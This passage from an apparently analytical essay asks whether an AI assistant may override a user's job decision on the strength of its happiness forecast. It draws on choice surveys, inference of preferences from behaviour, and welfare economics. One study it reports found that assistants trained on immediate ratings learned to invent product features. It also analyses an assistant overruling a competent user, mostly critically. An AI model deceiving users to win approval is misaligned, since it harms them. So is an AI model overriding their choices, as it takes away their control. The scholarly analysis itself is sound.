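They express the difference as two expected values of the same utility U, which adds up how good the outcomes of the user's decisions are for her:

foresight value = the U she expects, given what she believes after the conversation

hindsight value = the U that a separate model of the world predicts, given that model's own estimate of the state of the world after the conversation

An assistant can raise the first number by misleading her, but not the second, as long as the world model never sees what the assistant told her. The assistant can still affect the outcome by influencing what she decides to do.

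The training goes like this:

1. A simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, and the customer cannot.
2. The customer talks to two versions of the assistant and, in each case, buys a product or nothing.
3. The world model works out what happens next, for instance whether the television really has 8K resolution.
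4. A simulated evaluator, now aware of the outcome, picks the better of the two conversations.
5. The developer trains the assistant to produce conversations like the preferred one.

Liang and colleagues used the language model Llama-3.1-70B as both the customer and the world model, and trained two smaller Llama models as assistants. They gave the evaluator either limited information about the outcome ("partial hindsight") or all of it ("oracle hindsight"). A purchase that did not meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

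Training the assistant on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero. The assistant learned to claim features that the products did not have. Training it on ratings given with hindsight raised both satisfaction and utility.

The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked an assistant about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

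| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, participants liked the two assistants almost equally, though one had served them far worse. This is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor training signal, but much weaker evidence about regret in the ordinary sense. Participants didn't have to live with the television, and the researchers had supplied the requirement, so returning the product mostly meant noticing that it lacked the right feature. A participant could not discover that she had never cared about 8K resolution, which is the kind of mistake studied in research on mispredicted feelings.

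The experiment also avoids the problem of not knowing how the option not taken would have turned out, because the researchers had a table of every product's features and could calculate which purchase was best. The hindsight-trained assistant did better by that measure because it told customers the truth about what they had asked for, without needing to question their requests.

To use the method for the job offer, a developer would need a world model that simulated how the woman felt over a year in each city. Liang and colleagues respond to the worry that world models may be inaccurate by saying that the assistant has no incentive to distort them, but this removes only one source of error. If the world model gave too little weight to perceived freedom, as the models in the 2025 survey study did, its simulated users would be too content after an assistant overruled them. Training on their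 hindsight would then teach the assistant to overrule people more often.

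## Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

The argument for overriding the woman depends on the premise that people choose largely by predicting how the options will make them feel. If she doesn't choose that way, she might already expect to be less happy in the new city and want to go anyway. She would then learn nothing new from the assistant's forecast of 6 against 7, and there would be no misprediction to correct.

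To test the premise, researchers have to compare people's choices with how they expect to feel, not with how they turn out to feel. A man who takes a job and is unhappy in it may have mispredicted how he would feel. But if he expected when he took it that another job would make him happier, either he wanted something besides happiness or he chose by a rule that ignored his forecast.

### Sleep, friends and pay

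Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. Respondents read about choices between two options, and most said both which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed about 6.

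Benjamin and colleagues asked patients to imagine a choice similar to the woman's. In it, their employer was moving them to one of two offices where they could do exactly the same work. One was in a city where many of their friends lived, and paid 20% less than their current salary. The other was in a city where they knew nobody, and paid 10% more.

On average, people's two answers agreed 83% of the time. The table gives the results for some of the choices. The figures for students leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.

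| Option A or option B | Answers agreed | Chose B, expected to be happier with A | Chose A, expected to be happier with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| More sleep or more pay (patients) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more pay (students) | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Friends or more pay (patients) | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Sociable or selective college (students) | 75% | 22% | 3% |
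| Interesting internship or one that helps a career (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Stay up with friends or go to bed (students) | 77% | 6% | 17% |

About three in ten of the patients who chose the better-paid office expected to be happier at the other one. An assistant that warned these people they would be lonely would be telling them something they already believed. Students chose between an interesting internship and one that the survey described as good for their career but probably boring. Half of those who chose the one that would help their career expected to be happier in the interesting one.

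When people didn't choose the option they expected to make them happier, they usually chose money or career instead. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier. By contrast, the students who chose to stay up late, even though they expected to be happier going to bed, were probably giving in to temptation.

The economists included the choice between an apple and an orange as a check on their method, since little besides enjoyment could matter in it. As they expected, people nearly always picked the fruit they thought would make them happier. They based four other scenarios, including the two about college and internships, on decisions that students had listed as important to them. In these four, expected happiness was among the weakest guides to choice. The premise therefore seems to hold best for small decisions,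 where an assistant has little reason to intervene.

Even the 83% overstates how far people choose by happiness. Someone who would give up a little happiness for a lot of money will still choose the happier option if the money on offer is too small, so her choice will match her prediction of what would make her happier. Some patients imagined being a painter who could either earn more now or become famous after death, and answered at three levels of pay. At any one level, about 12% chose the option they expected to make them less happy. Among those whose answers moved consistently with pay, 22% made such a choice at one or more levels.

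These choices were hypothetical, and people may not do what they say they would. Some people may also have given different answers to the two questions because they assumed the researchers wanted a contrast. To check this, the researchers asked some respondents only one of the questions, and the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. About a third of the gap may therefore come from asking people both questions.

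Among the patients, answers about life satisfaction disagreed with choices 11% of the time, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness. This fits Kahneman's later view that people care more about being satisfied with their lives than about being happy. It also slightly strengthens the case for the woman's assistant, which forecasts life satisfaction.

### Purpose, control, family and status

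To find out what else people wanted, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on 11 other aspects of life, such as health, fun and romance. They then estimated how much each aspect contributed to the strength of a student's choice, holding the others fixed. The largest contributions were:

strength of choice = 0.46 × own happiness + 0.12 × sense of purpose + 0.08 × control over one's life + 0.08 × family's happiness + 0.06 × social status + smaller terms

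Students rated each aspect on a seven-point scale and the strength of their choice on a six-point scale. A one-point advantage in expected happiness counted about as much as a four-point advantage in purpose. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices within each scenario, the other 11 aspects alone accounted for 21%, and all 12 together accounted for 41%.

On these figures, happiness is easily the best single predictor of choice, so a defender of the argument could fairly say that the premise is mostly right. But purpose and control may also affect choice by raising expected happiness, and the equation includes that part of their influence in the weight on happiness. The economists think unmeasured aspects probably inflate that weight too. Happiness was also less dominant than average in the choice of internship, where it had a weight of only 0.27, compared with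 0.21 for family's happiness, 0.17 for purpose and 0.16 for status. Adding the other aspects for that choice raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 37%.

The weight on control is small, but an assistant that overrides someone takes control from her. If she values control partly for its own sake, even a perfect forecast of how she will feel about losing it leaves out some of what she loses.

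At the end of the survey, the researchers asked the students about any choices they had made against their own happiness. Only 7% said these were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they had weighed their own happiness against that of family or friends, or short-lived happiness against a long-term goal such as a successful career. The main results changed little when the researchers left out the students who admitted to mistakes or expected regret.

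The 7% is weaker evidence than it looks. The question was about reversals in general, so a student could deny making mistakes without recalling a particular choice. People also dislike admitting mistakes, and someone who always takes the higher salary may never have noticed that she is following a rule.

### Doctors choosing a hospital

A student who prefers the boring internship might expect it to make her happier at forty. Testing that requires predictions about later life and, preferably, a real choice. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin and the same co-authors (2014) collected both from 561 students at 23 American medical schools.

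New doctors in the United States train for three to seven years in a hospital residency. Medical students rank the programmes that interviewed them, the programmes rank the students, and a central system matches the two. The system gives students almost no reason to misreport their preferences, and most think about the decision for months. Shortly after submitting their rankings, the students in the study rated their top four programmes from 1 to 100 on expected happiness, life satisfaction and nine other features.

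The economists estimated how much weight each feature carried in the students' choices and in their expected feelings. Suppose a student gives two programmes the same ratings except on one feature, where one programme is 20 points better. The chance that she ranks the better one higher is

chance = e^(0.2b) / (1 + e^(0.2b))

where b is the weight of that feature. A feature with no weight gives 50%. Prestige had a weight of 2.5 in the students' choices, which gives 62%. The table applies the formula to five of the features.

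| Feature on which one programme is 20 points better | Chance of ranking it higher in the actual choice | Chance of ranking it higher on expected happiness | Chance of ranking it higher on expected life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% | 53% |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 63% | 52% | 53% |
| Career prospects | 65% | 54% | 59% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% | 63% |
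| Life seeming worthwhile | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Prestige and a partner's wishes counted for much more in the students' choices than in their expected feelings, and social life counted for less. The happiness they expected after residency doesn't seem to explain the difference. The students also predicted how happy each of their top three programmes would make them in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and after retirement. The economists combined these predictions with expected happiness during the residency, using the weights that best predicted the students' choices. On this lifetime measure, a programme with a 20-point advantage in prestige still had only about a 51% chance of ranking higher.

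When the researchers compared the programmes in pairs, students expected to be happier in the one they preferred 52% of the time, equally happy 27% and less happy 21%. Students' preferences and expected happiness probably differ more than these figures suggest, because students ranked the programmes first and may have adjusted their happiness ratings to fit. Only about 18% of the students invited took part, so the sample may not represent medical students in general.

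The last row of the table complicates the idea that people sacrifice happiness for meaning. The medical students gave a worthwhile life less weight in their choices than in their expected happiness, whereas purpose helped explain the Cornell students' choices beyond what expected happiness explained. The medical students gave up expected happiness mainly for prestige, career prospects and their partners' wishes. Deferring to a partner is easy to defend as a value. Choosing the more famous hospital might also reflect a value, or it might be a habit from years of competing for places.

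Less than 1% of the students said they had made a mistake in their ranking. I give this more weight than the Cornell students' denials, because these students had spent months on a real decision. But they had not yet started their residencies, so none of them knew how the choice would turn out.

### Trading happiness for health or income

In these surveys people predicted their own happiness. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, removed the need to predict by telling people how happy each life would be. They had about 13,000 people in Britain and the United States choose between a life high in happiness but low in something else and one low in happiness but high in that other thing. One choice was between a satisfying life without enough money to get by and an unsatisfying life with enough money.

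The researchers described happiness in three ways: satisfaction with life, feeling happy, and finding one's activities worthwhile. *Better the devil you know*, a follow-up by Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), gives the British results as ranges across the three descriptions. It found that 57% to 67% chose happiness over income, 59% to 69% over family, 62% to 72% over education and 71% to 82% over career. Only 29% to 43% chose it over health.

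Anyone who accepts the descriptions has no feelings to mispredict, so the third or more of people who chose income over happiness, and the majority who chose health, seem to have wanted something besides feeling good. But they may not have accepted the descriptions, since it is hard to imagine being satisfied without enough money to get by. LSE Business Review's *Would you choose to be happy?* reports that, for each life, about 15% of respondents doubted it was credible, and that the lives involving health were no less credible than the others.

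The preference for health could still come from a forecasting error if people assumed that illness would make them miserable, whatever the description said. In the 2021 survey of about 4,000 people, the researchers told a random half that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This information made people slightly more likely to choose the happy life. Failing to foresee adaptation therefore explains some of the preference for health, though a short passage may not have persuaded people who had never been seriously ill.

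People's own health mattered much more. Those in worse physical health were more likely to choose the happy life, and so were those who were already happy. Perhaps people who have lived with illness know that people can be ill and still be happy, which would mean the healthy are mistaken. Or perhaps everyone prefers to keep the good things they have.

The survey result most relevant to the woman is that few people would choose a successful career over being happy. But respondents chose between being happy and not being happy, while her assistant forecasts a difference of one point out of ten. Someone might readily accept a slightly less satisfying year for the sake of her career even if she would never choose to be unhappy for it.

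The researchers disagree about what such preferences mean. Paul Dolan writes in LSE Business Review that he is inclined to think people ought not to care about anything that doesn't contribute to their happiness, and that his co-authors think people should be free to pursue other goals. Their data cannot settle a disagreement about what people should want.

### The experience machine

Long before these surveys, philosophers argued that people want more than happiness. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), an earlier version of the paper by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, describes it as a machine that guarantees complete happiness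 for life, without the user knowing that the experience isn't real.

Nozick argued that if people cared only about how their lives felt, they would want to plug into the experience machine. Since most people, on reflection, do not want to, he concluded that they must care about something else. He suggested that they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality. If the woman wants to find out how good she is at the new work, a machine that made her feel successful would not give her what she wants.

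The strength of the argument depends on why people refuse the machine. They might worry that it will break down, even though the story rules this out. Or they might just prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives inside such a machine, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most should want to leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, only about half chose to leave. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, the large majority chose to stay.

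Dan Weijers, another philosopher, found in 2014 that most students rejected Nozick's original machine, but many gave reasons the story had told them to ignore. He then asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent much of his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither option was simply the status quo. A small majority favoured the machine.

These results suggest that the usual refusal to enter the machine greatly exaggerates how much people value reality, but they don't show that people value only feelings. About half of De Brigard's students, told nothing about their real lives, would have given up everything they knew to return to reality. Those who would have stayed may have cared about their friends and projects in the machine, not just about how pleasant life there was.

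Status quo bias adds little to the argument for overriding the woman, because she is asking to leave the life she knows, and attachment to that life cannot explain her request. Nozick's argument, if it works, shows that people want things besides good feelings. A defender of overriding can still reply that they would be better off with the good feelings, and no experiment could rule out that reply.

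### Choosing by rule

Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist, instead considers it a mistake when people choose against their own predicted happiness. As Benjamin and colleagues summarize his theory of "lay rationalism", people give too little weight to how they expect to feel and too much to considerations that seem rational, such as how much an option pays or how it scores on some measure. They follow a rule like "take the higher pay" even when they expect to enjoy the other option more.

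In a 1999 paper, Hsee asked people to imagine choosing between two free chocolates, a small one shaped like a heart and a larger, more expensive one shaped like a cockroach. Most chose the cockroach, but fewer than half expected to enjoy it more. A bigger chocolate is normally better because there is more to enjoy, so it is difficult to see what value the choice served for the many people who picked the cockroach without expecting to enjoy it more.

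Hsee's theory would also explain why people in the surveys repeatedly favoured money. One scenario offered a choice between a salary of $105,000 at a firm where colleagues earned $120,000 on average and a salary of $100,000 at a firm where they earned $85,000. Among the students, 14% chose the higher salary while expecting to be happier with the lower one, and only 2% did the opposite. Benjamin and colleagues note that Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin had found the same pattern in an experiment with 66 undergraduates. Tversky and Griffin thought that people choosing a salary attend mainly to its size, while people predicting their happiness attend more to how it compares with other salaries.

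If this is right, an assistant that pointed out the conflict would help the woman by her own standard. But the theory is most convincing for things like chocolate, where enjoyment is nearly all that matters. A salary can support a parent or pay for a child's education, and someone may have good reason to take it even if it makes her somewhat less happy.

People choosing between an apple and an orange nearly always chose the fruit they expected to make them happier. This result doesn't count against Hsee's theory, because neither fruit was bigger or more expensive, so people had no number to apply a rule to.

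Hsee's evidence also does not show that people who choose by rule end up less happy. Like the economists, he compared choices with predicted enjoyment, and those predictions could be wrong. The medical students provide some indirect evidence, because they gave social life less weight in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. Dunn and her colleagues' study of dormitories suggests that people's predictions of happiness already give social life too little weight. If the same is true of residencies, students who neglected social life lost more happiness than they expected to.

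### Errors and values

The two interpretations predict different things. If people choose against their own happiness because they follow a rule, they should often change their minds when someone points this out. The effect should also shrink when the survey omits the number the rule depends on, for instance by describing what each salary would buy without stating the amount. People who have lived with the results should also choose differently next time.

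If these choices express values, people should mostly stand by them after seeing the conflict. They should also be able to say what they gained, and choose differently if that gain disappears. A medical student who picked a programme for her partner's sake should rank it lower if they separate, even if she expects to be just as happy there.

The evidence fits a mixture of values and rules. The students' explanations, the medical students' months of deliberation and the small effect of telling people about adaptation favour values. The chocolates and the regular preference for bigger numbers favour rules. Another result from Benjamin and colleagues is particularly hard to explain by a rule. In a small pilot, they asked students to compare a world with the political and economic freedoms that women have gained in recent decades and a world without them. Some students chose the world in which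 they expected to be less happy, and more of these students chose the world with the freedoms than the world without them. The choice involved no salary or quantity, and few of those who gave up expected happiness for the freedoms would agree that they had made an error.

A better test would show people their two conflicting answers and ask whether they want to change either. But a patient who chose the better-paid office might keep her choice and revise her forecast, deciding that she would make friends there after all. That could be an honest second thought or an excuse, and an observer who saw only her choices would have even less evidence to judge by.

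The woman told her assistant that she expects to be happier if she goes, so her forecast and her request agree. That doesn't show that she is going because of the forecast. The survey of painters suggests a simple way to find out. The assistant could ask whether she would still want the job if it left her slightly less satisfied with her life than staying at home would. If she says no, her request depends on her forecast, and an error in the forecast is a reason to reconsider. If she says yes, the assistant has given her no reason to stay, even if it is right about the 6 and the 7.

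## Can an observer tell a forecasting error from a value?

Suppose the assistant is right that the woman will be less satisfied in the new city, and she has not said why she wants to go. She may have mispredicted her feelings, or she may want other things from the job enough to accept being less satisfied, or both. The assistant needs to know whether she would still want to go if she predicted her satisfaction accurately, and it can't learn that from her request alone.

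### A model of her choice

Let p be the gain in life satisfaction that a person expects from option A compared with option B. Let v be A's advantage in everything else she cares about, measured in the same points. If v is 0.4, the other attractions of A are worth as much to her as 0.4 points of satisfaction. If v is negative, her other concerns favour B. She picks A when

p + v > 0

For the woman, A is the new job and B is staying at home. A chance to find out how good she is at the work would raise v, and having to abandon a project at home would lower it.

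The assistant's forecasts of 6 and 7 imply a loss of one point, but a case with a smaller loss is more instructive. Suppose she expects to gain 0.5 points by moving, and the assistant correctly predicts that she will lose 0.4.

1. She asks to go, so 0.5 + v > 0, which means that v is above −0.5. Her request reveals nothing more.
2. Her satisfaction will really change by −0.4, so the move is right for her if −0.4 + v > 0, which means that v is above 0.4.
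3. Her request is therefore a mistake if v lies between −0.5 and 0.4. That interval is 0.9 wide, the same as the error in her forecast.

To go further, the assistant needs some idea of how large v is likely to be. Suppose that before she spoke, v was equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Her request rules out everything below −0.5, which leaves a range 1.5 wide. The move is a mistake in a part of that range 0.9 wide, so overriding her is right with probability 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6.

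Overriding saves her 0.4 points of satisfaction but takes v from her, so she gains 0.4 − v. The average v in the remaining range is its midpoint, 0.25, so her average gain is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The table repeats these steps for a wider starting range.

| | v starts between −1 and 1 | v starts between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range left after her request | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 |
| Width of that range | 1.5 | 2.5 |
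| Part in which moving is a mistake | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that overriding is right | 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6 | 0.9 ÷ 2.5 = 0.36 |
| Average v | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average gain from overriding | 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35 |

The forecast is equally good in both columns. Only the assistant's uncertainty about her values differs, and that difference turns a modest average gain into a larger average loss. The two outcomes balance when the starting range is −1.3 to 1.3.

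A bigger predicted loss can outweigh this uncertainty. If the assistant correctly predicted a one-point loss, overriding her would gain 0.25 points on average, even with the wider range. But language models that guessed people's satisfaction from survey profiles were off by more than 1.5 points on average, so an assistant could easily predict a one-point loss by mistake.

The calculation leaves out any harm from being overruled. If that harm exceeded 0.15 points, overriding would make her worse off on average in the first column too. But a defender of overriding who thinks only satisfaction counts would ignore v and record a gain of 0.4 every time, which is ends paternalism.

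### Why watching her for longer doesn't settle it

An assistant that had followed the woman for years might hope to work out v from her other choices. Let s be the true change in her satisfaction and b the error in her forecast, so that p = s + b. She then picks A when

s + b + v > 0

Suppose the assistant knows s for every choice she has made, and sees that she regularly accepts options that leave her up to 0.4 points less satisfied, but never more. It can conclude that b + v is about 0.4. She would make the same choices whether she overestimated her satisfaction by 0.4 each time and cared only about satisfaction, or forecast perfectly and wanted other things worth 0.4 points. The assistant can separate b from v in the job example only because she told it what she expects.

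Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number according to how much she wants it, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer can see neither of these directly, only her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help.

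For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. One example is enough to prove this: a planner that ignores what the person wants and always produces the behaviour in question fits every reward function equally well.

An observer who prefers the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may choose an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some absurd explanations have very short programs. The person might want nothing, or want exactly what she does and so never make a mistake, or want the opposite of everything she does and always fail to get it. Each of these explanations adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation takes a longer program because it has to specify which biases she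 has and how strong each one is.

Every sensible explanation of the woman's behaviour also has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both her wants and her planner. If her behaviour fits someone who wants a satisfying life and is fairly good at getting one, it fits equally well someone who wants a miserable life and is fairly bad at getting one.

Parts of this argument are less secure than the one-line proof. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal support, that sensible explanations are longer. The mirror image doesn't depend on that conjecture. Nobody would believe that the woman is seeking misery, but nothing she does could rule it out. They would reject the idea because of what they assume about people. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such beliefs about which wants are likely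 and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The starting range for v is one of these assumptions.

The same problem partly applies to her words, because telling the assistant what she expects is also behavior. Treating her statement as honest and accurate is a further assumption, though a fairly safe one.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who repeatedly choose among options and learn from how they turn out. If an option works 40% of the time but a user mistakes half of its failures for successes, it seems to her to work 70% of the time. She then behaves exactly like an accurate user whose option really works 70% of the time. An observer that sees only actions can only guess which user it is watching.

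They also show that an observer can sometimes find out by intervening. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an accurate user gives it up, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test can fail for users whose misperception doesn't depend on what they already believe. It would also be a terrible way to study the woman, because the assistant would have to make several weeks in the new city go badly for her to see whether she noticed.

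### Building in assumptions about error

An observer can infer a good deal with suitable assumptions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's wants, false beliefs and weakness for temptation together. In one of their invented examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but eats at a doughnut shop she passes on the way.

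Her route makes more sense if she set out for the café and gave in to temptation near the doughnut shop than if she wanted doughnuts from the start, because she could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. A program that assumed she always acts on her preferences would conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

To represent temptation, the program gives a reward d steps away 1/(1 + kd) of its full weight, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so the person takes the $100. When the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Alice's preference can switch in the same way as she approaches the shop.

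The program considers many possible people, each with a different combination of wants, beliefs, impatience and randomness. It scores each one with Bayes' rule:

probability of this person given the choices ∝ probability of the choices given this person × probability of this person beforehand

In one example, a character ate doughnuts in two episodes out of three, yet the program put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. That figure rose when Evans and colleagues assumed that people behave less randomly. It therefore depends on both the choices and the researchers' assumptions, much as the woman's 0.6 and 0.36 do.

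Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of such routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. People rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. This is good evidence that the program's inferences match people's in simple cases. It can't show that the program's inferences or people's are correct, because Alice is invented and there is no fact about what she wanted.

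An assistant could use the same method with the errors found in research on mispredicted feelings. Suppose that after bad days at work the woman asks it to accept the job, and every weekend she has second thoughts. Projection bias would explain that pattern, while a steady wish to go or to stay would not. The assistant would notice this only if its designers had listed projection bias as a possible error. If they left out an error she does make, the assistant would mistake its effects for a value.

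Designers could also apply such a list too bluntly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that give less weight to every answer in situations where people tend to be biased, because this also gives less weight to answers from people who avoided the bias. An assistant that discounted all requests to move because movers often mispredict how they will feel would also discount the request of a woman who had predicted correctly.

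Recent work extends this approach but still needs assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers how imperfect memory distorts a person's decisions, but assumes that the person and the observer both know how the task works. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a new city will affect the woman's feelings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and errors together, so that uncertainty about one carries over to the other, but it studies language models playing a game. A more general study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), works out how much ambiguity remains under several standard models of behaviour and concludes that eliminating it is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

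### What economists infer from choices

Economists traditionally avoided the problem by assuming that people choose what is best for them. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, show that even under this assumption, people's choices aren't enough to tell which situations make them better off. A person's happiness with an outcome may depend on what else she could have chosen. Someone who always shares her money because she enjoys sharing makes the same choices as someone who always shares only to avoid guilt and would be happier if the chance never came up.

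This matters because overriding a preference removes an option. Staying at home after turning the job down may feel quite different to the woman from staying because the assistant refused to accept it. An observer can't learn how different from her choices between going and staying, because she has both options whenever she chooses.

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that, with reasonable extra assumptions, choices can reveal a person's mistakes as well as her preferences. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads three times. A woman turns down a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and takes one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. The first bet is worth $105 on average and the second $102.50. If she wants more money rather than less, she must believe that tails is now more likely than heads.

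After another three heads, she turns down five oranges for heads and five apples for tails, and instead takes four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. Since she expects tails, she was choosing four oranges over five apples, so she must like oranges better. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, a shorter paper by Kőszegi and Rabin, describes such preferences as "revealed by behavior" even though her behaviour does not implement them.

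The method starts with choices where a person's aims are obvious and uses them to infer her beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have done this with tennis players, assuming that a server wants to win the game. An assistant could likewise invite the woman to bet on how satisfied people like her are a year after moving. It could learn from her bets whether she is too optimistic about moving in general, but it couldn't infer v from them, because her aims in taking the job are what is in doubt.

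One of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples is close to hers. People may become less happy when they move to a richer neighbourhood, because their new neighbours are better off. Some may move because they wrongly expect to keep comparing themselves with their old neighbours. Others may know they will feel envious and move anyway, because they would feel even worse if they stayed because of envy. Both groups could make the same move and be equally happy afterwards.

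Kőszegi and Rabin argue that policymakers often don't need to know which explanation is right, because they can compare how happy people are with and without the option. For example, Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2002 that people likely to smoke were happier where tobacco taxes were higher. A company could similarly assign users at random to an assistant that overrides them or one that doesn't, then compare the two groups' satisfaction. This would be a good way to find out which assistant leaves people more satisfied, and the scores would reflect any resentment at being overridden. But it would miss whatever users value beyond satisfaction, so the company still wouldn't know whether it had overruled errors or values.

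### When a choice counts as a mistake

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) want to keep basing judgements of welfare on people's own choices. When a person sometimes picks x and sometimes y from the same options, perhaps depending on the presentation, they leave the conflict unresolved. They call x unambiguously better for her only if she never picks y when x is available.

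They do allow an observer to set some choices aside. A choice is "suspect" if the person misperceived her options, for instance by overlooking one, forgetting a relevant fact or forecasting the consequences incorrectly. Evidence of the misperception can come from psychology or neuroscience as well as from her other choices. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right, and they plainly don't want to be run over.

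They define a choice as a mistake if it is suspect and the person's non-suspect choices contradict it. The woman's request could meet the first condition if the assistant has good evidence that she has mispredicted her feelings. It doesn't yet meet the second, which would require her to choose to stay when she understood what moving would be like. She has made only one choice about this job, whereas the tourist presumably makes the contrary choice every time he remembers to look right.

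The first condition also needs limits. Most people mispredict their feelings about most important events to some degree. If any such error made a choice suspect, hardly any important choices would be left that could count as evidence against a suspect one. For cases in which nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, such as severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. An assistant could try this with records of other movers, but the woman is a competent adult, and treating her this way would assume from the start that her own choices can't be trusted.

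### Asking for her reasons

The assistant could ask her why she wants to go. Even a vague answer may help a great deal. Suppose she convinces it that, satisfaction aside, she has more reason to go than to stay, so v is above 0. With the narrower starting range, v then lies between 0 and 1. Overriding her is right with probability 0.4 and loses 0.1 points on average, whereas before it gained 0.15. If she says instead that she is going only because she expects to be happier, v is close to 0.

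But her answer may not be reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. They also cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. People may also be poor at putting their preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through example choices than through written instructions, and often didn't realise which method worked better for them.

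The assistant could therefore copy the survey of painters and ask whether she would still take the job if it left her, say, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 points less satisfied than staying. Her answers would measure v directly, but the choices would still be hypothetical.

### Showing her the forecast

If the assistant tells her its forecast and she asks again to go, her second request is much more informative than her first. If she fully believes the forecast and still wants to go, v must be above 0.4, and overriding her would be wrong. Her second choice also comes close to what Bernheim and Rangel require, because she makes it after correcting the error.

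This matters even if she only partly believes the forecast. Suppose she moves halfway towards it, from expecting a gain of 0.5 to expecting a gain of 0.05. If she then repeats her request, v must be above −0.05. With the narrower starting range, the chance that overriding is right falls from 0.6 to 0.45 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.43. The average gain of 0.15 from overriding becomes an average loss of 0.075.

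A change of mind is harder to interpret. Kőszegi and Rabin note that reminding a patient about skin cancer may lead her to get a check-up even if she learns nothing new. An observer may not be able to tell whether the reminder corrected a mistake or changed what she wanted. Similarly, a warning about lonely weekends could correct the woman's focalism, or it could make her think only about loneliness. Repeating her request would be better evidence of what she wants than reversing it, because she would be resisting the assistant's influence, unless she repeated it only because the warning annoyed her.

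If she does reverse it, the assistant could ask her on Wednesday whether Monday's choice or Tuesday's should count. Bernheim and Rangel argue that this only adds a third choice to the conflict. Someone would then have to justify trusting Wednesday's choice, and asking her again on Thursday would raise the same problem.

### Watching experienced choosers

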